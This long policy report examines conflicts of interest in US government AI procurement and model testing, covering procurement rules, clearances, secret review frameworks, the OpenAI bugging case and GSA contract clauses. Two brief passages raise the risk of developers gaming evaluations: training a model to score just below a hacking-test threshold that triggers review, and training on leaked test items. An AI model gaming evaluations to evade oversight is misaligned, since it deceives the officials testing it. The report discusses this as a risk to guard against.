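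Three months later President Trump ordered the council to cut the whole regulation to what statutes require or what is needed for sound purchasing. The council first issued interim texts for agencies to adopt. Its interim Part 3, on improper business practices, left out the January proposal and deferred the subject to later policy, according to the law firm Crowell's *Part 3 Focus Points*. The interim Part 9, reproduced in Schwabe's *PART 9* (2025), still covered conflicts of interest. In September 2025 the government's regulatory agenda still listed the conflict rule as unfinished.

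Formal rulemaking started in June 2026 with proposals that included Parts 3 and 33 but not Part 9, which contains the conflict rules. The White House promised two more packages in *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026). One covering 16 parts followed in September, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Proposals change nothing until the council makes them final. The official edition of March 2026 still had the old conflict rules, whose definitions section defines only "marketing consultant". The council could not lawfully drop conflict rules altogether, because the 2022 act requires them.

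### The ban on obtaining bid secrets

The Procurement Integrity Act forbids anyone to knowingly obtain a competitor's bid information or the agency's evaluation records before the agency awards the contract. It also forbids officials and the government's advisers to disclose them. Bid information includes non-public cost data, labour rates, and any manufacturing methods or other material that the bidder has marked as protected (Greenberg Traurig, *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process*, 2026).

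Someone who trades such information for money, or uses it to gain a competitive advantage, risks up to five years in prison. The agency can cancel the competition or rescind the contract, and the June 2026 proposal would let it rescind the contract if a violation is more likely than not. A rival that suspects a violation must report it to the agency within 14 days of discovering the evidence, or GAO will not hear a protest about it. The proposal would also require an agency that doubts a bidder's markings to give the bidder up to 60 days to justify them.

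The ban is narrow. The Economic Policy Institute inferred that Musk had access to his competitors' contracting information, but access alone doesn't break the law, and a prosecutor would have to show that he knowingly obtained protected information. The ban also stops protecting each bid once the agency awards that contract, even though past prices are a good guide to future ones. It covers only competitive purchases made by contract, so it doesn't apply to software that a company supplies free or to "other transactions", the flexible agreements that the Pentagon uses for many technology prototypes.

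### A developer writes the test, then bids

Suppose the Labor Department wants an AI model to summarise unemployment appeals. It pays a developer, Alder, $2 million to design a two-part test, with one part on long case files and the other on tables of earnings. Alder recommends that the case files count for 60% of the score and the tables for 40%. The department agrees, sets a pass mark of 80, and invites bids for a $60 million contract. Alder bids against a rival, Birch.

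| Bidder | Case files | Tables | Score at 60/40 | Score at 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 70 | 82 | 78 |
| Birch | 75 | 90 | 81 | 84 |

Alder wins by one point with the weights it recommended and fails the test if they are reversed. Either weighting would be easy to defend, so an official reviewing the test might notice nothing wrong. Alder's engineers may even have chosen the weights honestly, since people who have built a model that reads long files well are likely to think reading long files matters.

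Alder also wrote the questions and answers. It could train its model on them, or on similar material, which would raise the model's score without making it better at summarising appeals. If the department asks Alder to mark the test, or uses Alder's model as an automatic marker, Alder's objectivity is also impaired.

The regulation generally bars a company from supplying a system if it prepared the work statement, which describes what the government will buy, or material that leads directly to that statement. The test looks much more like a requirement than a way of comparing bids, because its pass mark decides which models the department can buy, though Alder would argue that it only compares bids. Alder could still bid if more than one contractor had helped to prepare the work statement. It would also have a much stronger case if several developers had commented on a test that officials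 wrote and controlled.

An information barrier could keep the test questions from Alder's bidding team, but Alder would still gain from favourable scoring weights, whoever chose them. The department could ask an independent laboratory to reset the weights and write new questions, then give every bidder the same description of the test. A cleaner option would be a clause in the $2 million contract excluding Alder from the larger one, so that Alder could decide in advance which job it wanted. Most developers would choose the larger contract, and the department would have to find its test designers elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that expertise in testing advanced models has increasingly moved into private companies. With few other suppliers to choose from, an agency will be tempted to waive the exclusion.

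Birch can usually wait until the award to protest a rival's conflict of interest. But if Birch knows about Alder's role and the department has told it that Alder may compete, it has to protest before bids are due. Birch may never learn of Alder's role if the department doesn't disclose who designed the test.

### Rules for advanced models, written in private

None of these rules applies when the government consults companies about regulation, because it isn't buying anything. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced AI models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", organisations that get early access.

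OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's framework for testing AI models, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, the Office of the National Cyber Director discussed the framework at the White House with more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The White House confirmed that it would give the details only to the companies attending, Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

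The companies at the meeting had something close to unequal access, because they could plan their releases around terms that smaller developers could not read. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that small and open-source developers fear customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies. A company can also sell what it learns in such a consultation, as PwC's Australian firm did with confidential tax plans.

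The evidence that the companies biased the ground rules is much weaker. While officials were drafting the framework, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly proposed that it cover all highly capable models, whether or not developers publish their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to one source cited by Axios' *AI+ Government*. The framework reportedly left out open-weight models, so OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have lost on that point, while Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had opposed early limits on open models, got the result they preferred. All five took part in the talks, and no public evidence shows whose arguments persuaded officials. The government had also just shown its power over the companies by using an export-control order in June to shut down Anthropic's newest models, which stayed offline for 19 days.

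Keeping some of the process secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact hacking test could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the secrecy went further than needed to prevent this. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) notes that export-control rules have for decades published their thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping the government's assessment methods classified. The White House could similarly publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review.

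Officials should also publish how they choose trusted partners. De Mooy wrote that about 100 organisations had early access by August, with no published criteria. A security company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors has a commercial advantage, and the order gives industry a role in choosing the partners. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) warns that existing relationships could decide who is chosen.

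On 30 September, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that six companies had signed a further pact with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. The pact was announced publicly, but the companies still helped shape the standards that auditors would apply to them.

### Rivals' models in government hands

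Government testing also gives testers commercially valuable information, such as where an unreleased model fails, how its safeguards break and roughly when it will go on sale. The June order makes access subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", as quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Nolan reported that the government would hold submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail.

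Those protections against theft are sensible, but they may not stop misuse by an authorised tester with ties to a rival. In procurement, a contractor that sees other companies' confidential information while advising the government must agree with those companies to protect it and not use it for anything else. A similar agreement could cover model testing, but it would have to include officials on leave from AI developers, whom the Tech Force could place in a testing office. It is not public whether the framework contains such a term.

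The FAS memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income, unlike the cloud security assessors whom suppliers pay. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year. It also criticises the NSA for both helping to set the classified standard and deciding which models meet it. Under the proposal, the NSA would still make the final decision but would receive an outside technical report first. This would address the companies' conflicts of interest better than the government's, because the agencies that pay the centres would still choose the questions.

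### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The civilian body that tests advanced models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since.

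Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits an earlier report by The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

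That arrangement has advantages. The unit has a tiny budget, no permanent director and little influence, and some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring it prominence and money. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give it more of both. But Cairncross's office led the August meeting with the companies. If the reports are right, he would oversee people who test the models of companies his office negotiated with. An unfavourable finding could reflect badly on his own framework as well as on the developer.

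Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Nobody has reported an altered finding, but one would be hard to detect because the centre has stopped publishing its assessments of models. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told it to stop within days of the June order, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

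## Security clearances for people and companies

The hacking test used to decide which AI models the White House reviews is classified, and so is much of the military work that AI developers compete for. To take part, people and companies need a clearance, a finding that the government may give them classified information. The checks behind a clearance are much more thorough than those in the Privacy Act or the ethics rules. But the US government designed them to keep secrets from foreign powers, and almost none of them address how an American might use those secrets to benefit their own business.

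### From sponsorship to continuous checks

A person can get a clearance only if a federal agency, or a company that already holds a clearance, sponsors her for a job that requires access to classified information. She then fills in a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare her answers with police, court and credit records. For Top Secret, the highest of three levels, they also interview her and people who know her. The most sensitive intelligence programmes require further approval.

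An official called an adjudicator then applies the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each one lists facts that raise a concern and facts that ease it. Unpaid debts count against an applicant, for example, but less if she lost her job and has kept to a repayment plan. The adjudicator weighs all the facts together, including how serious and how recent the conduct was, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

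Very few facts automatically disqualify a person from a clearance. The main one is current illegal drug use, since no agency may clear a current user. For most other problems, an agency can grant a waiver if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the concern, or it can attach conditions such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements.

A clearance only makes a person eligible to see classified information. Before she sees a particular document, its holder must decide that she needs it for an authorised government task. This need-to-know decision resembles the Privacy Act exception of the same name, but judges usually don't review it.

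Agencies used to repeat the background investigation every few years, but they have largely replaced this with automated searches that pick up new arrests or debts. Cleared people must also report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts, under one of the directives in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance*. The system still has known faults. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reported that auditors were pressing the director of national intelligence's office in July to act on vetting recommendations.

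Getting a first clearance usually takes two to six months or longer, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which wants agencies to give Tech Force recruits interim clearances. An interim clearance lets someone start work after a clean initial review while the full investigation continues. The institute suspects that agencies overestimate the risk of an unfavorable final decision. This is probably true for young engineers, who have short histories, but less clearly so for senior company figures, who are more likely to have the foreign business ties that slow a case down.

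### Testing the guidelines on an owner

Suppose the founder of an American AI developer applies for a Top Secret clearance. He is a citizen with no debts, no arrests and no foreign investors. He wants his company to become the government's only AI supplier and his political allies to stay in power for as long as possible.

Only the guideline on allegiance mentions influencing the government. It covers people who support doing so by force or "any other illegal or unconstitutional means". Donations, lobbying and friends in high office are lawful, so they raise no concern. The guideline on finances covers debt and unexplained wealth, which may come from spying for a foreign service, but the founder can explain his wealth. The guideline on foreign influence refers to a "personal conflict of interest" arising from business holdings, but only holdings in a foreign country or a foreign business.

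The guideline on outside activities comes closest to covering a founder who uses what he has read under his clearance to steer his own company. It applies to work for a domestic organisation engaged in "analysis, discussion, or publication of material" on defence, intelligence, foreign affairs or protected technology, which might include an AI developer that publishes research on military uses. But the guideline's stated concern is that such work could lead to a leak, and steering a company this way is not a leak. A security office can also remove the concern by finding that the work does not conflict with the founder's security duties.

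Two other guidelines would matter only if he passed secrets to business contacts or read files he did not need, and somebody noticed. Under the guideline on personal conduct, releasing an employer's confidential information also counts against an applicant, so a record of guarding the company's secrets helps him.

A good reason to keep political ambition out of the guidelines is that every administration could use such a guideline against its critics. Something similar happened in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission stripped J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, of his clearance. The hearing covered his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as well as his past links to communists. In 2022 the Energy Department voided the decision because the process had been flawed.

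Commercial interests are easier to define, because shares and contracts are matters of fact. But the rules would need a fourteenth guideline before an adjudicator could clear the founder on condition that he sees nothing about rivals' products or planned purchases. They currently allow conditions only to mitigate a security concern, and a domestic business interest isn't one.

### Clearing a company

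A company needs a facility clearance before its staff can do classified work. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company because of a real need to share classified information with it, so a company cannot apply just to be ready for future bids. The national industrial security rules require the company to be organised under US law and to have a good record of honest business. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for guarding against insider threats must hold personal clearances. Other directors and owners can also get cleared, or the board can pass a resolution that excludes them from classified information.

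The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. A company is subject to it when a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct the company in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. The company must declare, for instance, whether foreigners own 5% or more of any class of its shares, sit on its board or lend it money, and whether one foreign source supplies 5% or more of its revenue. A Pentagon instruction described by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) also requires officials to identify a contractor's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, before awarding certain contracts. They then assess whether those owners give a foreign power influence over the company.

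A company under foreign influence cannot hold a facility clearance until it has mitigated that influence, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, which ranks the five ways of doing so from least to most intrusive.

| Instrument | Typical case | Effect on the foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A small stake with no right to a board seat | The board bars the owner from classified information |
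| Security control agreement | A minority stake with a right to a board seat | The owner keeps its director, and a cleared American with no ties to it joins the board |
| Special security agreement | A majority stake or effective control | Independent, cleared Americans must outnumber the owner's directors, and the most sensitive material may need a special finding |
| Voting trust | A majority stake or effective control | The owner transfers legal title in its shares to approved American trustees |
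| Proxy agreement | A majority stake or effective control | The owner keeps title but gives most of its votes to approved Americans |

Under a voting trust or proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives up nearly every power except the right to profits. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* adds that the company must be able to survive as a business independent of its foreign investor.

Suppose an AI developer called Cedar sells 8% of its shares to a Gulf state's investment fund. If the fund gets no board seat, a board resolution is enough. If the fund raises its stake to 20% and appoints a director, Cedar needs a security control agreement. At 60%, it needs one of the three stricter instruments. If an American billionaire then buys out the fund and the other shareholders, Cedar no longer needs any agreement. He can appoint the entire board, see whatever his own clearance and assignments allow, and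 use what he learns to direct Cedar's staff.

So the government already has an established way to keep an owner away from a company's secrets, and a proxy agreement would work just as well on an American. Congress could require one, or something lighter, from the owner of any supplier that agencies cannot replace. There are serious objections to such a requirement. It would take control of property from citizens who had done nothing wrong, some founders would refuse government work, and an administration could use it against an owner it disliked. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, while the company had a Top Secret facility clearance, makes that last fear hard to dismiss. A milder rule could put one independent director on the board and list the information the owner may not see, though a determined owner would find ways around it.

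### What a president can grant

The thirteen guidelines do not apply to the president or vice-president, and apply to some of their staff only if the president or vice-president chooses. Citing a backlog of investigations, Trump signed a memorandum on 20 January 2025 that gave people in the Executive Office of the President immediate interim Top Secret clearances, including access to the most protected intelligence, for up to six months. The White House counsel drew up the list of names and could add to it. An interim clearance ordinarily follows an initial review of the applicant, but the memorandum did not require that review. DOGE's central office was part of the Executive Office, so its staff could have been on the list, which the White House did not publish.

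A new administration needs staff who can read intelligence on its first day, and a newly elected president has a fair claim to choose his own advisers. But the order replaced an investigation with a political appointee's list, and a recruit from a technology company could gain access that way as easily as a campaign aide could.

Courts give presidents wide latitude over security clearances. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job when the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to the board that reviews federal dismissals. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not review the merits of the clearance decision. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the power to control access to secrets comes mainly from the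 president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Congress could provide for such a review, but had not done so.

*Egan* concerned a refusal to grant a clearance. People who lose clearances have since had some success arguing that the government was punishing them for their speech or associations. In May 2025, for instance, federal judges struck down presidential orders that penalised the law firms Perkins Coie and Jenner & Block, including by suspending their lawyers' clearances. The government appealed. When a president gives a clearance to someone who should not have one, it is hard to find anyone who could sue, because the grant does not injure any particular person in a way that courts recognise.

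In February 2025 the US Agency for International Development reportedly put its two top security officials on leave after they refused to let DOGE staff into classified areas. Katie Miller, who worked for DOGE, said that nobody had seen classified material without the proper clearance. Even if she was right, need-to-know decisions offer little protection when the officials who make them can lose their posts for refusing access.

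### Musk's clearance

Musk already held a Top Secret clearance when he joined the government, because SpaceX launches military and intelligence satellites. In 2024 Senator Shaheen's office published a letter to the Pentagon's inspector general that described SpaceX as deeply integrated into defence and intelligence work in space and cited the strict rules on reporting contacts with Russian officials.

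That December The New York Times, in an article carried by the Deccan Herald, reported that Musk and SpaceX had repeatedly failed to follow those reporting rules, partly by leaving out details of his meetings with foreign leaders. Its sources were company insiders and internal documents. Three reviews were under way, one begun earlier in the year by the Pentagon's inspector general and the others in November by the Air Force and the Pentagon's intelligence office. The Air Force had also recently refused Musk a higher level of access, citing security risks.

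The reporting rules work much better for employees than for owners. A company must report security problems among its cleared staff to the government, which is easy enough when the person involved is a technician. At SpaceX, though, security staff had to report on Elon Musk, who could fire them.

None of the three reviews has led to a published finding, and no agency has announced any change to Musk's clearance. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, and Musk took charge of DOGE. In April the House Oversight Democrats (2025) listed all three as compromised investigations in a letter to the Pentagon. In October 2025 Judge Cote, who also heard the OPM case, ruled that DCSA could not withhold a list of Musk's clearances that the Times had requested.

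If an ordinary launch engineer had failed to report meetings with foreign leaders, officials could have suspended her clearance immediately and SpaceX would have replaced her. Suspending Musk's could have put the company's classified work in doubt, and the military had few other ways to get its satellites into orbit. The Air Force let SpaceX carry on but kept Musk away from the most sensitive programmes. I think this was the best option available, but it limited only what Musk knew, and he could still give the company orders. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Trump, he said that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying crews to the space station, but he withdrew the threat within hours.

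The government's dependence on Elon Musk's companies has not eased. The advocacy group Democracy Defenders Fund counts at least $10 billion in new federal contracts for them since he left DOGE, in *Trump Administration Has Benefited Elon Musk’s Businesses Across 25 Federal Agencies* (2026). Novelly (2026) reported in November that Congress may look into how the military came to rely so heavily on SpaceX, in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms*.

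Musk's business interests did once openly affect what he could see. In March 2025 the Times reported that the Pentagon planned to brief him on its plans for a war with China. Trump denied it and said he would not show such plans to a businessman, adding that Musk had businesses in China and might be "susceptible". The president made this need-to-know decision himself, and his concern was a foreign interest, so the same objection would not have applied to a briefing on which AI models the Army intended to buy.

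### The recording device at OpenAI

Most people at an AI developer never go through the clearance process, because only those who do classified work and the managers responsible for it need clearances. A cleared company must run an insider-threat programme, which means appointing a senior official, training cleared staff to notice warning signs, monitoring classified networks and reporting what it finds. The company largely makes its own rules for its ordinary offices and networks.

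A case at OpenAI illustrates this gap. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had installed it about two days earlier. Camera footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined in July 2025, near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations. The Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

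In later filings, prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of meetings, some of which Alfozan had transcribed with AI and sorted by date and content, according to the local site Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They also say he was in regular contact with Saudi officials and a member of the royal family. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. In early December, he was free on a $1 million bond while prosecutors asked a judge to revoke it. His lawyer says he has complied with its terms, and no court has decided whether he is guilty.

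If the allegations are true, OpenAI found the device within days but had missed many earlier recordings. Meetings in that room often covered the company's dealings with the government, its research and its product plans. This information could be useful to a foreign state even if it isn't classified, and an agency has little say over where its supplier discusses it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), staff had warned about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

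AI developers have since described stricter measures. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs watching its own staff. In its share-listing documents, Anthropic warns of job applicants with false identities and of governments pressuring staff after they join. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Because these security teams work for the companies, they are better placed to catch another engineer with a recorder than to police their own executives.

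The government could go further and vet everyone who handles the most advanced models. Clearance investigators are trained to find undisclosed contacts with foreign officials, so vetting would probably have helped in a case like Alfozan's. But only US citizens can get a full clearance, and many of the researchers who build these models at American AI laboratories aren't citizens, so requiring one would shut them out.

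## Contract terms and technical limits on suppliers

Few of an AI developer's staff have security clearances, so an agency that buys its model relies on two other controls. The contract records what the supplier has promised, and the design of the agency's computer systems determines what the supplier can do, regardless of those promises.

### The budget office's memos and GSA's clause

The White House budget office issued two memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. If a system strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety, the agency must test it before use, assess its effects, have a person oversee it and offer a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. They must bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and must protect themselves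 against becoming dependent on one supplier. Neither memo covers national security systems.

A memo binds only the agencies, so a supplier is not bound by the ban on training unless the contracting officer includes it in the contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, therefore drafted a standard clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, applied to AI systems in general. The second, in June, covered only large language models, judging by the new title reported in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The June draft leaves out the statistical models that suit tax and payment data best, so a supplier of fraud-scoring software is bound only by the terms of its own contract.

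Companies objected to both drafts. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and that Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that complained about its treatment of open-source AI and its political-neutrality terms. GSA announced the final text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

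The clause is a class deviation, meaning GSA has departed from its own regulation without yet rewriting it. It operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no set date. Contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November.

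| Issue | M-25-22, binding agencies | GSA's clause, binding suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Agencies must settle data and intellectual property rights in the contract | The government owns inputs, outputs and custom work |
| Training | No training of public or commercial models on non-public data without consent | The June draft banned improving any language model with government data |
| Model changes | Notice before the supplier adds new AI features | Notice within seven days of identifying a harmful change |
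| Testing | Terms that let the agency monitor performance regularly | The agency may run its own automated tests on the deployed system |
| Leaving | Portable data and models, transparent pricing | Documented deletion of government data and custom work |

The clause takes precedence over a supplier's terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. The clause does not apply when a contractor uses AI only on its own internal systems (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). So if a consultant pastes an agency's documents into a commercial chatbot to write a report, the agency has to rely on older confidentiality terms.

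### Ownership, training and deletion

Limits on how suppliers use government data matter more than ownership terms, because a supplier can learn a great deal from a file the government owns. GSA's June draft banned training, fine-tuning or "otherwise improving" a language model with government data, including a model run by someone else, according to Holland & Knight (2026). That wording is broad enough to cover a developer that never trains on an agency's files but studies them to decide how to improve its next commercial model.

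The final clause also protects what GSA calls government usage context, meaning records that exist because officials used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. For example, if a tax agency's investigators asked their assistant four hundred questions in one week about a particular kind of trust, no single question would be secret, but a tax adviser who saw them all could tell where the next audits would fall. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test in July and was "obviously thrilled" with the change.

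The definition covers only records, so it doesn't cover what an engineer has learned about how the tax agency's software fails. Another change slightly favours the supplier because outputs no longer include "technical system-level generated information". That phrase might cover system logs unless they reveal how the agency works, and the agency may need those logs to prove that the supplier broke the contract.

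A ban on training with agency data is hard to check because the supplier trains its models on its own machines, and the right to test the deployed system doesn't include a right to inspect training data. An agency can plant canaries, which are invented records containing strings that exist nowhere else, and later test whether the supplier's commercial model can complete them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) to measure how much a language model memorises. A completed canary gives the agency grounds to ask the supplier for an explanation, but a negative result shows little, because a model can learn from millions of files without being able to reproduce any of them.

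Under the June draft, suppliers may keep government data only as long as reasonably necessary and may not move it from agreed premises or approved cloud services without written consent, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*. When the contract ends, the supplier must delete the data and the custom work, and document the deletion. The deletion requirement explicitly covers fine-tuned model weights, search indexes, caches and backups, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026), a technology blogger's reading of the final text.

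That list is well drafted, because a supplier could otherwise delete the uploaded files and keep a model trained on them. But the agency has to export what it needs before deletion, since it has its own legal duty to keep records. Some of what it owns will not be much use elsewhere, because fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of one model and the adjustments don't work on a rival supplier's model.

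### Notice of changes, and time to test

Suppose a supplier updates its model on 1 March, the update weakens the model's safeguards, and the supplier identifies the problem on 20 March. Under GSA's clause, it has until 27 March to notify the agency. The agency could therefore use the weaker model for 26 days without the supplier breaching the contract. M-25-22 calls for notice before new AI features are added, which is better protection, although a supplier can't give advance notice of a fault it hasn't found.

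When a supplier retires a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency run the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If the agency bought through an integrator, a firm that builds services on another company's model, the integrator has much less control. It must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to meet the other requirements. Law Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which notified developers on 30 September 2026 that one of its Claude Sonnet models would retire on 30 November, 61 days later.

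Thirty days is enough for an agency that already has test cases and a record of the old model's results. An agency without these will need the month to prepare them. The clause lets the government run its own tests on the version of the system its staff use, which matters because a model can behave differently once a supplier adds instructions, filters and a search tool.

### Near-free offers and the cost of leaving

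In August and September 2025, GSA announced a series of very cheap AI deals under OneGov, its programme for negotiating prices for the whole government. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the $1, Google charged 47 cents, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that GSA was still signing discount deals in October 2026, when a small Maryland firm agreed to cut its prices until September 2028.

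Microsoft is the obvious precedent. In 2021, after several serious hacks, the Biden White House asked technology companies to help secure federal systems. Microsoft offered agencies its premium security features free for a limited time and sent consultants to install them. In Renee Dudley's 2024 investigation for ProPublica, former Microsoft staff said the company expected agencies to start paying when the trial ended, because removing the products would be costly and disruptive. Many did pay, and rival security firms lost business. Microsoft replied that it had been answering an urgent government request. That was true, and the agencies' security probably did improve, so officials would have found the offer hard to refuse.

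A rough calculation shows how a free year can pay for itself. An agency with 10,000 staff takes an assistant for $1. A year later a rival offers an equally good one for $240 per person per year. To switch, the agency would have to:

- retrain 10,000 people for two hours each, at $60 an hour: $1.2 million
- rebuild 40 connections to its own software, at $50,000 each: $2 million
- repeat its testing and security review: $0.9 million
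- pay for the new product during a two-month overlap: $0.4 million

Leaving the first supplier would cost the agency $4.5 million in total, or $150 per person per year over a three-year contract. The supplier can therefore charge up to $390 per person per year before the agency saves money by leaving. At that price, the agency pays $4.5 million more over the contract than it would at the rival's price. It saved about $2.4 million in the free year, so it ends up about $2.1 million worse off, and the same problem comes back at the next renewal.

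The agency can lower these costs before signing. If its software connects to the assistant through an interface that also works with other models, rebuilding might cost $0.5 million. With test cases ready, the review might cost $0.4 million. The switch would then cost $2.5 million, and the most the supplier could overcharge would fall to about $83 per person. M-25-22's portability requirements are meant to reduce switching costs in this way.

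GSA's clause is less helpful here. If the government terminates a contract because the supplier is at fault, the clause caps the supplier's liability for the costs of shutting the system down at 25% of the affected order, which is 25 cents on a $1 order.

Fears that the 2025 offers will lock agencies in may be overdone, since the Treasury dropped Claude within about a week of President Trump's order. Most of the $4.5 million in the example comes from connections to other software and training. The cheap offers will matter more if agencies use the free period to build the assistant into the systems that process claims.

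### What happens to one request

If a caseworker at the tax agency asks the assistant to summarise a taxpayer's file, several technical limits determine who else could see the file or interfere with the answer.

The first requirement is least privilege, which means that an AI assistant for caseworkers should be able to open only the files that the caseworker using it may open, and only for cases assigned to her. Agencies often break this rule by accident, because a common way to build such an assistant is to copy every document into one search index, which lets anyone who can ask the assistant a question search everything.

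Separation of duties prevents people from granting themselves access and engineers from approving their own software changes, so an insider needs an accomplice to misuse the system. At OPM in 2025, by contrast, some DOGE staff had permissions that let them alter both the data and the logs of their own activity.

For each request, the system logs who asked, which file the assistant opened, which version of the model answered and when. The agency sends each log entry straight to storage that accepts new entries but no edits and is run by a team with no other role in the system. It can also add to each entry a short digital fingerprint computed from the previous entry. If anyone later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match.

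Encryption scrambles a stored file so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the cloud company holds the key, its administrators can read the file. The agency can instead keep the key in its own hardware, so that the cloud company has to request each use and the agency can log or refuse each request. When the contract ends, the agency does not have to trust the supplier to delete the data, because destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including backups the supplier forgot about.

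Encryption keys cannot protect a file while an AI model is reading it, because the model cannot summarise encrypted text and the system has to decrypt the file first. For those few seconds, whoever controls the machine could copy the file. Specialised chips can shield data during processing, which reduces this risk, but it is safest for the agency to control the machine.

| Where the model runs | Who could read the file in use | Who installs a new version | Who can stop it |
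|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's commercial service | The developer | The developer | The developer |
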